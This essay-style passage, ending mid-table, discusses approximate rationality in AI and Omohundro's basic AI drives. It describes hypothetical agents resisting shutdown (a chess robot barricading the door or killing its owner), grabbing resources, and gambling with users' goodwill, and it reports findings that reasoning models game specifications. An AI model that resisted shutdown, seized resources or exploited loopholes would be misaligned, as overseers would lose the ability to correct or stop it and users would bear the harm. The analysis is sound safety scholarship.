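# Approximate rationality in AI systems: are bounded agents more dangerous than perfectly rational ones?

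## What does it mean for an AI system to be approximately rational?

An agent is approximately rational if it pursues its goals sensibly but imperfectly, because perfect pursuit would take more computation, knowledge or care than it has. A perfectly rational agent, an ideal from economics and decision theory, always takes the action with the highest expected utility given its beliefs, however much computation that requires. No chess program, robot or language model does this outside very simple settings, so every real AI system is an approximately rational, or bounded, agent.

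The gap between perfect and approximate rationality matters to AI safety because researchers derived some of the field's best-known warnings by assuming a perfectly rational agent. In *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that rational systems tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and will do harm unless they are designed very carefully. In systems that only approximate the ideal, those tendencies may be weaker, or they may be just as strong and accompanied by new kinds of failure.

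### Expected utility

*Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) uses Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence, as an example of a system that ought to be rational. It describes each interception as using two missiles at $50,000 apiece, while the incoming rockets are often crude, inaccurate and worth a few hundred dollars, so firing at everything would be wasteful. If the radar data give a rocket a 1% chance of doing $2 million of damage, the expected harm is $20,000, and it makes no sense to spend $100,000 to prevent it. At a 30% chance, the expected harm is $600,000, and the system should fire as long as its interceptors stop more than one rocket in six.

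A utility function extends this calculation to everything the designers care about, including lives, by giving each outcome a number. The expected utility of an action is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that outcome.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, they can be represented by a single utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out these conditions as three axioms. First, the agent can rank any two prospects, and its rankings never form a cycle. Second, no prospect is infinitely better than another, so if the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, it finds some gamble between P and R exactly as good as Q. Third, if the agent prefers P to Q, it still prefers P when both are mixed with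 the same chance of the same third prospect. Preferences that meet these conditions are called coherent, and an agent that has them acts as if it were maximising its expected utility, whether or not it ever calculates it.

Omohundro's formula for the rational action covers a sequence of N steps. At each step, the system receives a sensation, meaning whatever its sensors report, and takes an action. The utility function scores the entire sequence of sensations. A prior probability distribution, which encodes what the system believes before it starts, gives the probability of each sequence under each course of action. To choose an action, the system considers every available action and all the sequences of sensations that could follow, assuming that it will also choose rationally at every later step. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each sequence by its probability and adds up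 the products, then takes the action with the largest total. Learning needs no separate rule because the sensations so far have already changed the probabilities.

An agent can be perfectly rational without being omniscient, because its expected utility is calculated from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. An Iron Dome system that wasted interceptors on harmless rockets because of a faulty radar could still be perfectly rational.

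### What exact rationality costs

Computing the formula directly takes on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ steps, where N is the number of time steps, S the number of possible sensations and A the number of possible actions. With ten of each, that is about 10²¹ steps, which a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish in about 17 minutes. Doubling the horizon to 20 time steps raises the count to about 2 × 10⁴¹, and the same computer would need about 6 × 10¹⁵ years, several hundred thousand times the age of the universe. Ten sensations is also unrealistically few, since one grey pixel in an ordinary digital image can take 256 values. More efficient methods help when a problem has a convenient structure, but Omohundro concludes that a system has to approximate in most environments.

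The world also changes while the agent computes. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) uses the term "calculative rationality" for the property of eventually returning what would have been the right choice when the computation began. A chess program can have this property and still lose on time because it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

Even an agent with nothing left to learn about the outside world may find perfect rationality impractical. The theory requires people to act on every logical consequence of what they know. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would therefore have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could account for the time and effort of thinking, and suspected but could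 not prove that the attempt would lead to paradox. Russell and Subramanian describe a practical version of this difficulty. If a program first works out how much to think about each decision, it has to solve an additional problem, which is often harder than the decision itself.

### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon proposed looking for an acceptable option instead of the best one. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, describes a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before the next arrives. The seller doesn't need to forecast all possible offers, only to compare each one with a standard, which Simon called an aspiration level. This strategy of taking the first option that meets the standard soon became known as satisficing. Its drawback is that the seller may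 accept $16,000 the day before someone offers $25,000.

Selective search can vastly reduce the number of possibilities an agent has to examine. From the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ legal variations for the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. Simon tried looking only for clearly won positions and the moves that led to them, and in two test positions he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations.

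How far a satisficing agent falls short of the ideal can vary. In Simon's 1978 Nobel lecture, aspiration levels rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. A satisficer whose standard adapts in this way might match optimal choice in the long run, once the effort of searching is taken into account. The lecture also describes a different approach, which is to find the exact optimum of a simplified world. For example, smoothing out a factory's production requires a very difficult calculation, but if the managers assume that all their costs follow quadratic curves, the best rule becomes easy to compute. That rule is optimal for the simplified factory and, with luck, decent for the real one. So a bounded agent may be optimising very hard within a model that leaves things out.

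Approximation can also change an agent's goal, because decision makers who cannot tell how their actions affect a goal tend to adopt a narrower one that they can connect to their actions. In Milwaukee, Simon noticed that two agencies running the city's playgrounds agreed about the purpose of the programme but quarrelled constantly over money. Neither could measure how much good another dollar of maintenance or supervision would do. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green oasis, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place for children to play under guidance, and each judged spending by that view.

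### Judging the program instead of the act

Simon's recipe leaves open whether some other method would do better on the same machine. Russell and Subramanian address this with a standard they call bounded optimality. If V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M across a set of environments E, then the bounded-optimal program is the l that maximizes V among all the programs M can run. Unlike perfect rationality, which requires the best conceivable behaviour even if no program could produce it in time, bounded optimality requires only the best that the machine can produce, so some program always meets the standard, though nobody may know which.

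Russell and Subramanian's running example is a machine that sorts mail and has three methods for reading an address. The quick method takes 2 seconds and is worth 0.2 on average, the middling one takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7. The next letter arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and a reading that is unfinished by then is worth nothing. The slow method finishes in time for 30% of letters, so running it alone averages 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 per letter. The middling method finishes for half of them and averages 0.25, and no sequence of the three beats that. The middling program is therefore the better one to install, even though it gives a worse answer than the slow one would when a letter happens to allow nine seconds.

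This places the rationality in the designer or training process, which does the optimising in advance. The finished program need not contain any representation of the utility function, so an agent whose internal workings look like a set of reflexes can still pursue a goal very effectively. Omohundro's notion of a bounded agent, the rationally shaped system, is similar. It is the best system that a fully rational designer could build within a given limit on computation.

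Psychologists have borrowed the idea to explain human thought. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) define the best heuristic, or rule of thumb, as the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the expected value of the time and mental effort it uses. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may take the second because all its payoffs lie between $5.50 and $9.75, and never look at the other five. This could be a mistake if only winnings matter, but it may be the best choice once effort is counted. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have mostly solved this trade-off beforehand, so people don't have to work out how much to think each time.

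Language models that reason in writing before they answer may do something comparable. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) asked models from the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families to work out from a list of trials which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome. The models mostly tested pairs one by one when there were very few candidates, but with more candidates they shifted towards going through the trials and crossing off the pairs that each one ruled out. They shifted less, and the Qwen models hardly at all, in puzzles where a single trial could rule out only a few pairs. The models did this without any explicit reward for saving computation, and Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges by itself when models get room to reason. The results fit that conclusion, but I don't find them compelling, because puzzle size and the number of trials account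 for only a modest part of the variation in strategy (a pseudo-R² of 0.16), and the models could have learned the switch from worked solutions in their training data.

Longer reasoning does not reliably bring a model closer to the ideal, either. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Thinking Hurts* that the gains shrink as the reasoning budget grows, and that models reasoning at length sometimes abandon correct answers they had already found. In Russell and Subramanian's model, extra time can never lower the quality of the answer because the machine keeps the best one it has found so far, but language models have no such guarantee.

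### Boltzmann choice

Another way to model a bounded agent is to treat its shortcomings as noise. Under Boltzmann choice, the agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(U/T), where U is the option's utility and T is a temperature that sets how noisy the choice is.

If three options have utilities 10, 5 and 0, their weights at temperature 1 are e¹⁰, e⁵ and e⁰, or roughly 22,026, 148 and 1. The agent chooses each option in proportion to its weight, so it picks the best one 99.3% of the time. At temperature 5 the weights are e², e¹ and e⁰, or about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the best option's share drops to about 66.5%.

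| Temperature | Utility 10 | Utility 5 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.67% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% |

The model covers the whole range from random choice to perfect choice with a single parameter, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists among its advantages. Agents in the model also make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

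The exponential has a rationale beyond convenience. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), the agent starts with default probabilities for its options, and deliberation multiplies each by an exponential of the option's utility. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) interprets the inverse of the temperature as the resources available for deliberating. An agent with hardly any time acts on its defaults, and with more time it moves towards the best option. On this account, the noise in a hurried agent's choices favours its defaults, so the harm it does depends on what those defaults are.

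Two weaknesses of the model matter for any argument about safety. First, temperature is meaningful only relative to a scale of utility, because, as *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) explains, an observer can infer only the product of the inverse temperature and that scale from an agent's choices. Multiplying the three utilities by ten while leaving the temperature at 5 raises the best option's share from 66.5% to over 99.99%. Second, the model handles near-copies badly, which *LESS is More* (2020) calls the duplicates problem. If the worst option is split into ten trivially different versions, an agent at temperature 5 picks one of them half the time and the best option only 37% of the time. But a robot isn't more likely to drop a cup just because it can drop it in ten slightly different ways. Modellers can fix this problem by grouping similar options before they apply the formula.

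### Kinds of limit and kinds of danger

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) reviewed AI research in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and found no unified definition of "rational". Some researchers use the word to mean correct reasoning, while others mean behaviour that achieves the best expected outcome, whatever reasoning produced it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treat any departure from maximising expected utility as irrational, but point out that such departures can be useful. For instance, learning systems take random actions to discover better ones.

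Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also caution that language models are trained to predict the next word or word-piece, while people judge their output for truth and good sense, so an answer that looks irrational may be a success by the standard of training. Rewarding correct final answers, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model, narrows the mismatch. But judging a system to be only approximately rational always presupposes a goal, and for language models the judgment can depend on which goal we choose.

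Limits on what an agent knows are different from limits on how well it chooses. Simon's lecture says an agent can fall short of omniscience because it doesn't know all its alternatives, is uncertain about outside events, or can't calculate the consequences. Iron Dome could fail through ignorance if its radar misjudged where a rocket would land. Even with perfect data, it could fail if 40 rockets came at once and it had to compare the trillion or so ways of firing at some and ignoring the rest. Faster hardware would help with that comparison, but it wouldn't correct the radar's error, and the système would act on the error sooner. Ignorance of outside facts does not by itself make an agent less than perfectly rational, because perfect rationality is judged relative to the agent's beliefs. Ignorance counts as a bound when the agent's own limits cause it, for example when its memory is too small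 to keep what its sensors reported.

Designers also limit AI systems on purpose. A quantilizer, a design from the safety literature, picks at random among the better options that a trusted source might have chosen, even when it could find the best one. A deliberate limit like this lasts only as long as someone or something maintains it, whereas limits caused by a shortage of computation recede as computers improve.

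"More dangerous" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to harm that an agent pursues consistently or to harm that it does erratically, and the same change can reduce one while increasing the other. Suppose an AI agent keeps a company's accounts, and its designers have mistakenly given it a utility function that scores embezzling at 10, honest bookkeeping at 5 and wiping the records at 0. At temperature 1, the agent embezzles 99.3% of the time and wipes the records about once in 22,000 choices. At temperature 5, it embezzles about two-thirds of the time and wipes the records about once in 11 choices. Whether the noisier agent is safer depends on how bad wiping the records is compared with embezzling.

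That comparison holds capability fixed, since both bookkeepers have the same knowledge and options and differ only in how consistently they choose the best option. In practice, a program usually comes closer to the ideal because it has more computation or a better model of the world, so it may also find options that a cruder program would never consider, such as a way into the payroll system. Bounded agents could therefore be safer because they are less capable, even if noisy choice does not make an agent safer at a given level of capability.

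## Why would a resource-limited agent behave anti-socially?

The bookkeeping agent embezzled because its designers had mistakenly given it a utility function that rewarded theft. Omohundro's best-known argument is that even if an agent's goal has nothing wrong with it, the agent may steal, deceive or resist shutdown, because those actions help it reach the goal and nothing in the goal counts against them. Omohundro calls this behaviour anti-social, and extends the argument from perfectly rational agents to agents with limited computation. A shortage of money, time or goodwill can also make an agent harmful, but for a different reason, and even if the agent reasons perfectly.

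### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008) introduced the argument with a chess-playing robot whose utility function counts only the games it wins against good opponents. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains that an unplugged robot wins no games, so preventing the unplugging becomes a subgoal. This is a problem for a common answer roboticists give when asked about safety, that they can always unplug the machine.

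Suppose a chess-playing robot wins ten games a day and would otherwise run for another thousand days, but its owner intends to unplug it tonight. It can spend its last day playing, which is worth ten games, or barricading the door, which has a 1% chance of keeping the owner out for good. The robot barricades the door because doing so is worth about 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 games. If it expects the owner to keep trying, it also has a reason to kill the owner, because its goal counts only chess wins and assigns no penalty to murder. Even if the robot had overestimated the value of the barricade fivefold, barricading the door would still be the right choice by its own standard.

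The other subgoals follow from similar reasoning. The robot would win more games with more computing power, or with money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to copy itself if its utility function counts the copies' wins. It would resist an attempt to make it also play checkers, because that would leave less time for chess. Omohundro calls these subgoals drives because they serve almost any goal, and sorts them into self-protection, acquiring resources, using resources efficiently and self-improvement.

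Forbidding harmful actions one at a time is not very effective. An article on the website of Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro's company, imagines the robot robbing people who use cash machines. Its designers could make it averse to being within ten feet of a cash machine, but then it could rob people from just outside that distance. If they gave it the value that stealing money is wrong, it could steal something else. If they made it averse to taking things by force, it could hire someone to do it. Money would still be useful for chess after each change.

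The same article calls the drives economic, meaning that a system can ignore them but does worse by its own measure if it does. Omohundro (2016) mentions exceptions in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

### Rationally shaped systems

So far the robot calculates expected utilities without error. To extend the argument to real machines, Omohundro has to say which imperfect agents it covers, because an agent could be irrational in many ways. It could be certain of false laws of physics, for example, or want to be wrong about the world. Omohundro (2011), in *Minds Making Minds*, sets such cases aside because, he argues, the systems we care about were shaped for a purpose. Evolution shapes organisms to survive and replicate, markets shape companies to make profits, and researchers shape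 AI systems to do useful work.

The model has two parts, a shaper and a shaped system. The shaped system is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. At each step, its new state depends on its previous state and its latest sensation, Mₜ = T(Sₜ, Mₜ₋₁), and its action depends only on the new state. The shaper is perfectly rational. It looks through a class C of automata that fit within some limit on memory and computing time, and picks the one that maximises

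Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N | A₁, …, A_N),

where the sum runs over all the sequences of sensations and the A's are the actions that the automaton would take. This is nearly the formula for rational action again, except that the shaper chooses a whole machine once instead of choosing an action at every step. The utility function U and the prior P both belong to the shaper.

Which automaton is best depends on how much computation the class allows. With almost none, an automaton can only repeat a single action, but that may be enough. If food is at the left end of a corridor and an electric shock is at the right end, an automaton that always moves left does as well as a perfectly rational agent would.

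With a little more computation, a creature can respond to stimuli. Suppose it lives on a grid with food in the middle and shocks around the edge. It can sense only whether it is left of, right of or level with the middle horizontally, and above, below or level with it vertically. With nine possible readings and five actions (four directions and staying still), there are 5⁹, or about two million, ways to assign an action to each reading. The shaper installs one that brings the creature to the food, so the creature never has to weigh its options.

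Learning becomes worthwhile when the shaper doesn't know something that matters. If the system will face two levers with unknown payoffs, the shaper can't install the right choice in advance, so it installs a procedure for trying both levers for a while and then continuing to pull the one that seems better.

A system with still more computation can deliberate. If it might face any of several complicated environments, and its memory is too small to hold full instructions for all of them, the shaper can give it a compressed model of each. The system then identifies its environment, expands the matching model, and searches it for a good plan. The next level is meta-reasoning, in which the system also manages its own thinking, for example by deciding how long to spend on a problem or what to delegate. A self-improving system goes further and redesigns itself. At the highest level, the system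 has enough computation to use the formula for rational action directly, so it doesn't need to improve its reasoning.

More computation never makes the best available automaton worse, because a machine can leave spare capacity unused. But each addition usually helps less than the last, and in a simple environment further additions soon stop helping. If computation uses resources, the shaper should stop adding it when the next unit would use more than it brings in. Omohundro uses this reasoning to explain why insects persist alongside mammals. In a simple enough niche, a larger brain would use more resources than it helps the animal gain. A system low on this ladder may therefore be doing as well as any system could in its environment.

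### Does an insect have drives?

Omohundro has put the claim about limited systems in several ways. In the 2011 slides, rationally shaped systems have the same drives as fully rational ones, while the abstract of a talk from that year says this happens "in many regimes". In 2012 Omohundro wrote that the drives apply to bounded systems "almost as strongly" as to fully rational ones, because they are so fundamental to achieving goals. In the 2013 version, Omohundro limits the claim to sufficiently powerful systems. Weaker systems may not be able to act fully on their motivations at first, but Omohundro expects them to gain resources and improve themselves until they can.

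These statements have weaker support than those about perfectly rational systems. The slides present as theorems, under stated assumptions, that rational systems resist shutdown and seek more resources, but they include no matching theorem for shaped systems. Omohundro's evidence in 2012 was mainly that simple animals behave this way. He pointed out that insects expertly avoid predators even though their actions are entirely pre-programmed, and that many creatures do little besides fighting, fleeing, feeding and reproducing.

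The model explains why a shaped system might protect itself. If dodging predators raises the shaper's expected utility, then an automaton that dodges will beat one that doesn't, other things being equal. But when memory is scarce, defence often takes states away from other tasks, so the shaper has to think the threat likely enough to justify using them. If a shaper is designing a chess automaton with only a hundred states, and thinks it very unlikely that anyone will unplug it, the shaper should use all hundred for chess.

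It is also doubtful that the resulting behaviour is a drive. Suppose an insect jumps whenever a shadow passes over it, and a collector hangs a net where it will land. An insect that understood the net would stay put, but a pre-programmed one jumps into it, and would do so again the next day, because it cannot work out whether jumping still helps.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) offers a test that captures this difference. A system counts as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour if the effects of its actions changed. Humans pass, because they usually adapt once they have the information. A thermostat fails, because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater so that switching it on cooled the room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass when taken together. By the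 same reasoning, the insect's self-protection should be attributed to the insect and evolution together. The insect alone has only the intent of whatever shaped it, which in evolution's case is something that works like an intent.

An article in Scientific American describes the contrasting case of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its off switch because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. This incentive is neither innate nor put there by humans. The difference from a reflex matters for safety because a reflex covers only the threats that whoever shaped it allowed for, whereas the robot could respond to a newly fitted off switch.

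Drives in the sense of subgoals therefore seem to begin at about the level of deliberation, where a system can use a model of the world to work out that being unplugged would stop it from playing chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) attaches a similar condition to one of his claims, that systems will try to make their own goals explicit. The systems need at least some ability to model the future effects of their actions and reason about them.

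The prediction that weaker systems will grow until they can act on their drives also applies only to systems that can plan. A thermostat will never look for a bigger processor. A system that can plan might, if it works out that more computation would help, though whether that growth would make it fully rational is a separate question. A system that can't plan grows only if its shaper enlarges it, as AI companies routinely do when they replace a model with a larger one. Omohundro's advice against giving a system harmful motivations, even if it is too weak to act on them, therefore still makes sense where the prediction fails.

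Who is at risk also depends on the shaper. If a perfectly rational engineer built a stimulus-response machine and took every consequence into account, the machine would not harm anything the engineer cared about, unless the benefit outweighed the harm or the limit on computation ruled out anything better. A simple system is generally anti-social only if its shaper is indifferent to the victims, as evolution is when it shapes a mosquito. An automatic training process that scores a chess machine only on games won would be indifferent in the same way. With more sophisticated systems, even a well-meaning designer can cause trouble by giving the machine a simplified goal and leaving it to find the means.

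Language models are hard to place on the ladder. *Discovering Agents* treats the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, because its parameters no longer change. Yet a language model told that the heater now cools the room can act accordingly without retraining, which is close to how people pass the test.

Language model agents' behaviour when survival is at stake varies from model to model. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct* (2025) placed models in a simulated landscape where they had to gather energy and could share with or attack one another. Once they had plenty of energy and had reached a limit on reproduction, agents running GPT-4.1-mini stayed in the rich patches, while those running GPT-4o kept exploring. More energy was presumably of little use by then, so GPT-4.1-mini's behaviour is easy to reconcile with rational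 choice, but GPT-4o's needs explaining. It could reflect an exploration drive of the kind Omohundro predicts, or a pattern learned from human writing about explorers.

### A program that searches only chess moves

A more basic objection is that chess programs are nothing like the chess robot. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, points out that a chess program's designers define the space it searches, and that this space contains only chess. Extra computing power lets the program search further among chess moves, but it can't lead the program to consider threatening its opponent, because that isn't a chess move. On this view, the program's goal also has meaning only within that space, because it concerns positions on a board.

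The objection is correct about ordinary chess programs, which have far surpassed human players without trying to protect their power supplies. Omohundro's theorems don't cover these programs, because one assumption on his 2011 slides is that the agent's actions are effective, and a chess program has no action that affects whether it stays switched on.

The best reply starts from the post's own concession that a program with options beyond the game could be expected to find the tactics Omohundro describes. The post even says we shouldn't be surprised if a military drone that had learned chess killed its opponent. It regards this as begging the question, because the danger then comes from the wider search space. But designers now widen that space on purpose. An AI agent with a command line and web access can take a vast range of actions, few of which its designers have considered individually.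 And if a user tells it in plain English to win a game of chess, the goal isn't limited to positions on a board.

There is evidence that language models use this freedom in ways their designers didn't intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for specification gaming in models that reason in writing before they answer. A model games a specification when it exploits a loophole to meet the literal terms of a task. The paper found this behavior in a wide variety of models, including some from every frontier AI company. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason increased it substantially, and models also exploited loopholes more often when allowed more reasoning effort. Standard countermeasures applied while the models were in use did not fully eliminate it.

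Exploiting a loophole is very different from resisting shutdown. Exploitation also isn't inevitable, since at least one model had a low exploit rate in most of the test environments. The effect of reasoning effort is still relevant to bounded agents because it suggests that a tighter limit on computation can reduce some unwanted behaviour.

A wide range of options doesn't make the drives overwhelming, however. People have about the widest range of any agent, and many of them turn down promotions, give money away or risk their lives for strangers. People have many goals, and beyond a certain point more money or power does little for most of them. The chess robot is dangerous partly because its only goal is to win games, and no number of wins is enough.

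### When the budget runs out

Limited resources can also change what an agent does even when it reasons flawlessly. Omohundro mentions that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals to promote a marketer's products, while a richer one would refuse. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of a related problem, in which an agent has a budget and must stop when it runs out.

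Each round, the agent chooses an action and receives a positive or negative reward, which changes its budget. The budget can't go below zero, and if it reaches zero the agent collects nothing more. An agent with budget b can therefore lose at most b. If R is the ordinary reward, the agent effectively receives the larger of R and −b, which Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the clipped reward. This resembles limited liability, where shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. A trading agent would be in this position if its task ended when the firm went bankrupt but its human employer still owed money.

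The main example is an AI assistant that tries to satisfy its user. The budget is the user's remaining goodwill, and the conversation ends when it runs out. The assistant can ask a vague question, give a moderate answer or give an extreme, deeply detailed one. A satisfied user is worth 10 points, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100.

| Choice | Possible results | Expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 |
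|---|---|---|---|
| Vague question | Neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

Without a budget, the moderate answer is best, with an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The extreme answer's is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If the assistant has a budget of 10 and one round left, it loses 10 points in either bad outcome. The moderate answer is then worth 9 − 1 = 8 to the assistant and the extreme answer 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, so it gives the extreme answer. If that answer turns out badly, the user bears the other 90 points of the loss.

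The effect can occur even when the assistant still has goodwill to spare. With one round left and a budget b between 20 and 100, the moderate answer is worth its full 7 points and the extreme answer is worth 9.5 − 0.05b, so the assistant prefers the extreme answer when b is below 50. Above 50, it would bear enough of the loss itself that the moderate answer is better.

When many rounds remain, the same pressure can make the agent too cautious, because it will collect the rewards from later rounds only if it survives. Suppose the assistant has a budget of 10 and 300 rounds to go, worth about 7 points each. A 5% chance of ending the conversation reduces its expected future reward by roughly 100 points. Compared with a vague question, the extreme answer would gain it 8 more points in this round and, by building up the budget faster, save it about 50 points later. These gains are smaller than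 the expected loss, so the assistant asks vague questions until it has more than 20 points and can survive a dissatisfied user. By the original scores, each of these questions is worth 6 points less than a moderate answer. That sacrifice makes sense if the user would lose all the remaining rounds when the conversation ended, but it is too cautious if the user could start another conversation.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. When an agent is close to the end and its budget is small enough, it favours the action with the best upside and ignores how bad the downside is. When its budget is small but its future is long, it takes the action most likely to keep it going, even if that action improves its chance of survival only slightly. With a large enough budget, it maximises expected reward, and the budget it needs for this falls as the end approaches.

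These results complicate Omohundro's account of self-protection. The chess robot barricades the door because it still has thousands of games to play, but the assistant in its last round has no future to protect, so it risks having the conversation shut down.

### Remedies for scarcity

Penalising the worst outcome more heavily, by changing −100 to −1,000, would make no difference to an assistant that can lose only 10 points. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding a safe alternative instead. They prove that designers can always steer the agent away from a given outcome in this way if there are two actions with no possible outcomes in common. In the example, the vague question leads only to a neutral user, which the extreme answer never does, so the designers can raise the score for a neutral user. With a budget of 10 and one round left, an extra 8 points would make the two choices equal,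 and anything more would make the assistant ask the question.

This prevents the disaster, but by the original scores a vague question is worth only 1 point, less than either answer. The designers would have trouble getting the moderate answer they wanted, because raising the score for a satisfied user increases the value of the extreme answer slightly more than that of the moderate one. If they changed only the score for a dissatisfied user, they would have to raise it above zero, which would reward the assistant for annoying people.

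Another remedy is to have the agent plan over a longer horizon, so that it has more to lose by stopping. The necessary increase is roughly proportional to the total reward the agent expects, divided by the safer action's advantage in survival. In the assistant example, the agent gives up the risky answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. But a longer horizon can make the agent more cautious than some users would want, as in the 300-round case. Jarne Ornia and colleagues support both remedies with mathematical arguments and the assistant example, but do not test them on deployed systems.

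A designer might also remove the clipping by deducting the full 100 points from the agent even though the conversation has ended. The agent would then go back to choosing the moderate answer in the last round. This would work only if someone could measure the loss afterwards, which may be difficult when the user has left.

Limited computation can add to the problem. An agent with too little computation to plan more than a few rounds ahead may gamble because it ignores later rounds. But scarcity is enough to cause the problem by itself. The assistant in the example knows all the probabilities and computes the best policy exactly, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues list this assumption of perfect rationality as a limitation of their model. Better reasoning would not make this assistant safer, because the gamble is the best choice by the measure it uses.

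They also tested five language models on a small game. The player starts with $1 and chooses one of two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1, while the golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends if the player runs out of money. Over three rounds, a player who starts with gold and then chooses well ends with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for one who starts with silver and then chooses well. Over ten rounds, silver is the better start.

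Three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) made the right choice in both games when they were allowed to think as long as they needed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before answering, took silver both times. In the three-round game, the reasoning models also took silver when prompted for a fast, intuitive answer.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues don't offer this as statistical evidence, and the transcripts give further reason for caution. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose silver using a calculation that counted a last-round loss as the full $10, so it had not consistently applied the limit on its losses. Choosing gold in the three-round game isn't harmful unless someone else has to cover the other $9.

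If someone did, the models that answered quickly would have been safer, though for a poor reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet justified its quick answer by saying it couldn't afford to risk the golden coin with only $1. That rule is sound with ten rounds to play but wrong with three.

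## Does seeking power require optimal decisions?

Omohundro had theorems about perfectly rational systems but none about systems with limited computation. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) partly filled that gap in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that, in simple models, most goals lead an agent to stay alive and keep its options open, even if it chooses somewhat randomly, settles for a good enough option or deliberately picks the worst one. This happens because an agent can usually reach more outcomes alive than dead. But "most goals" refers to a count of possible goals, and the proof doesn't show how likely real AI systems are to have those goals.

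### Proofs about ideal agents

The earlier proofs assumed an agent that always finds the best strategy. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions, where an agent can use resources from one region to act in another. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, but could gain resources there that would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy involves taking resources from that region. An agent that cares a little about the region still takes them if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the region.

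In their toy example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a 0 to a 1. If it doesn't care about a region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every bit there or all but one. If it does care, it burns the bits or sets them to 1, and leaves at most one 0. Anyone who lived in the region and wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would lose that pattern in either case.

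Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model may not be much help in predicting which strategies a bounded agent would find. They are confident only that a powerful approximate maximiser would very likely strip the region of resources if it could work out how.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. They define the agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of goals. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. If the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, only where it ends up matters, and shutdown is only one of the possibilities. They prove that most reward functions therefore make it optimal for such an agent to avoid shutdown.

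However, optimal agents don't always seek power. In one small environment, one move scores 3/4 on the measure of power and the other scores 2/3, but the higher-scoring move is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn goals and is a detour for the rest. It still scores higher because the measure averages how much agents could achieve across goals, so large gains for a few goals can outweigh small losses for many.

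### Pac-Man with three endings

Turner and Tadepalli explain their result with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right, he survives and can finish with an apple or a cherry. They ignore the game's usual score and let the agent's goal be any assignment of the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes of death, apple and cherry.

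There are six such assignments. They form the goal's orbit, the set of all goals that result from reassigning the same utilities to different outcomes.

| Assignment | Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
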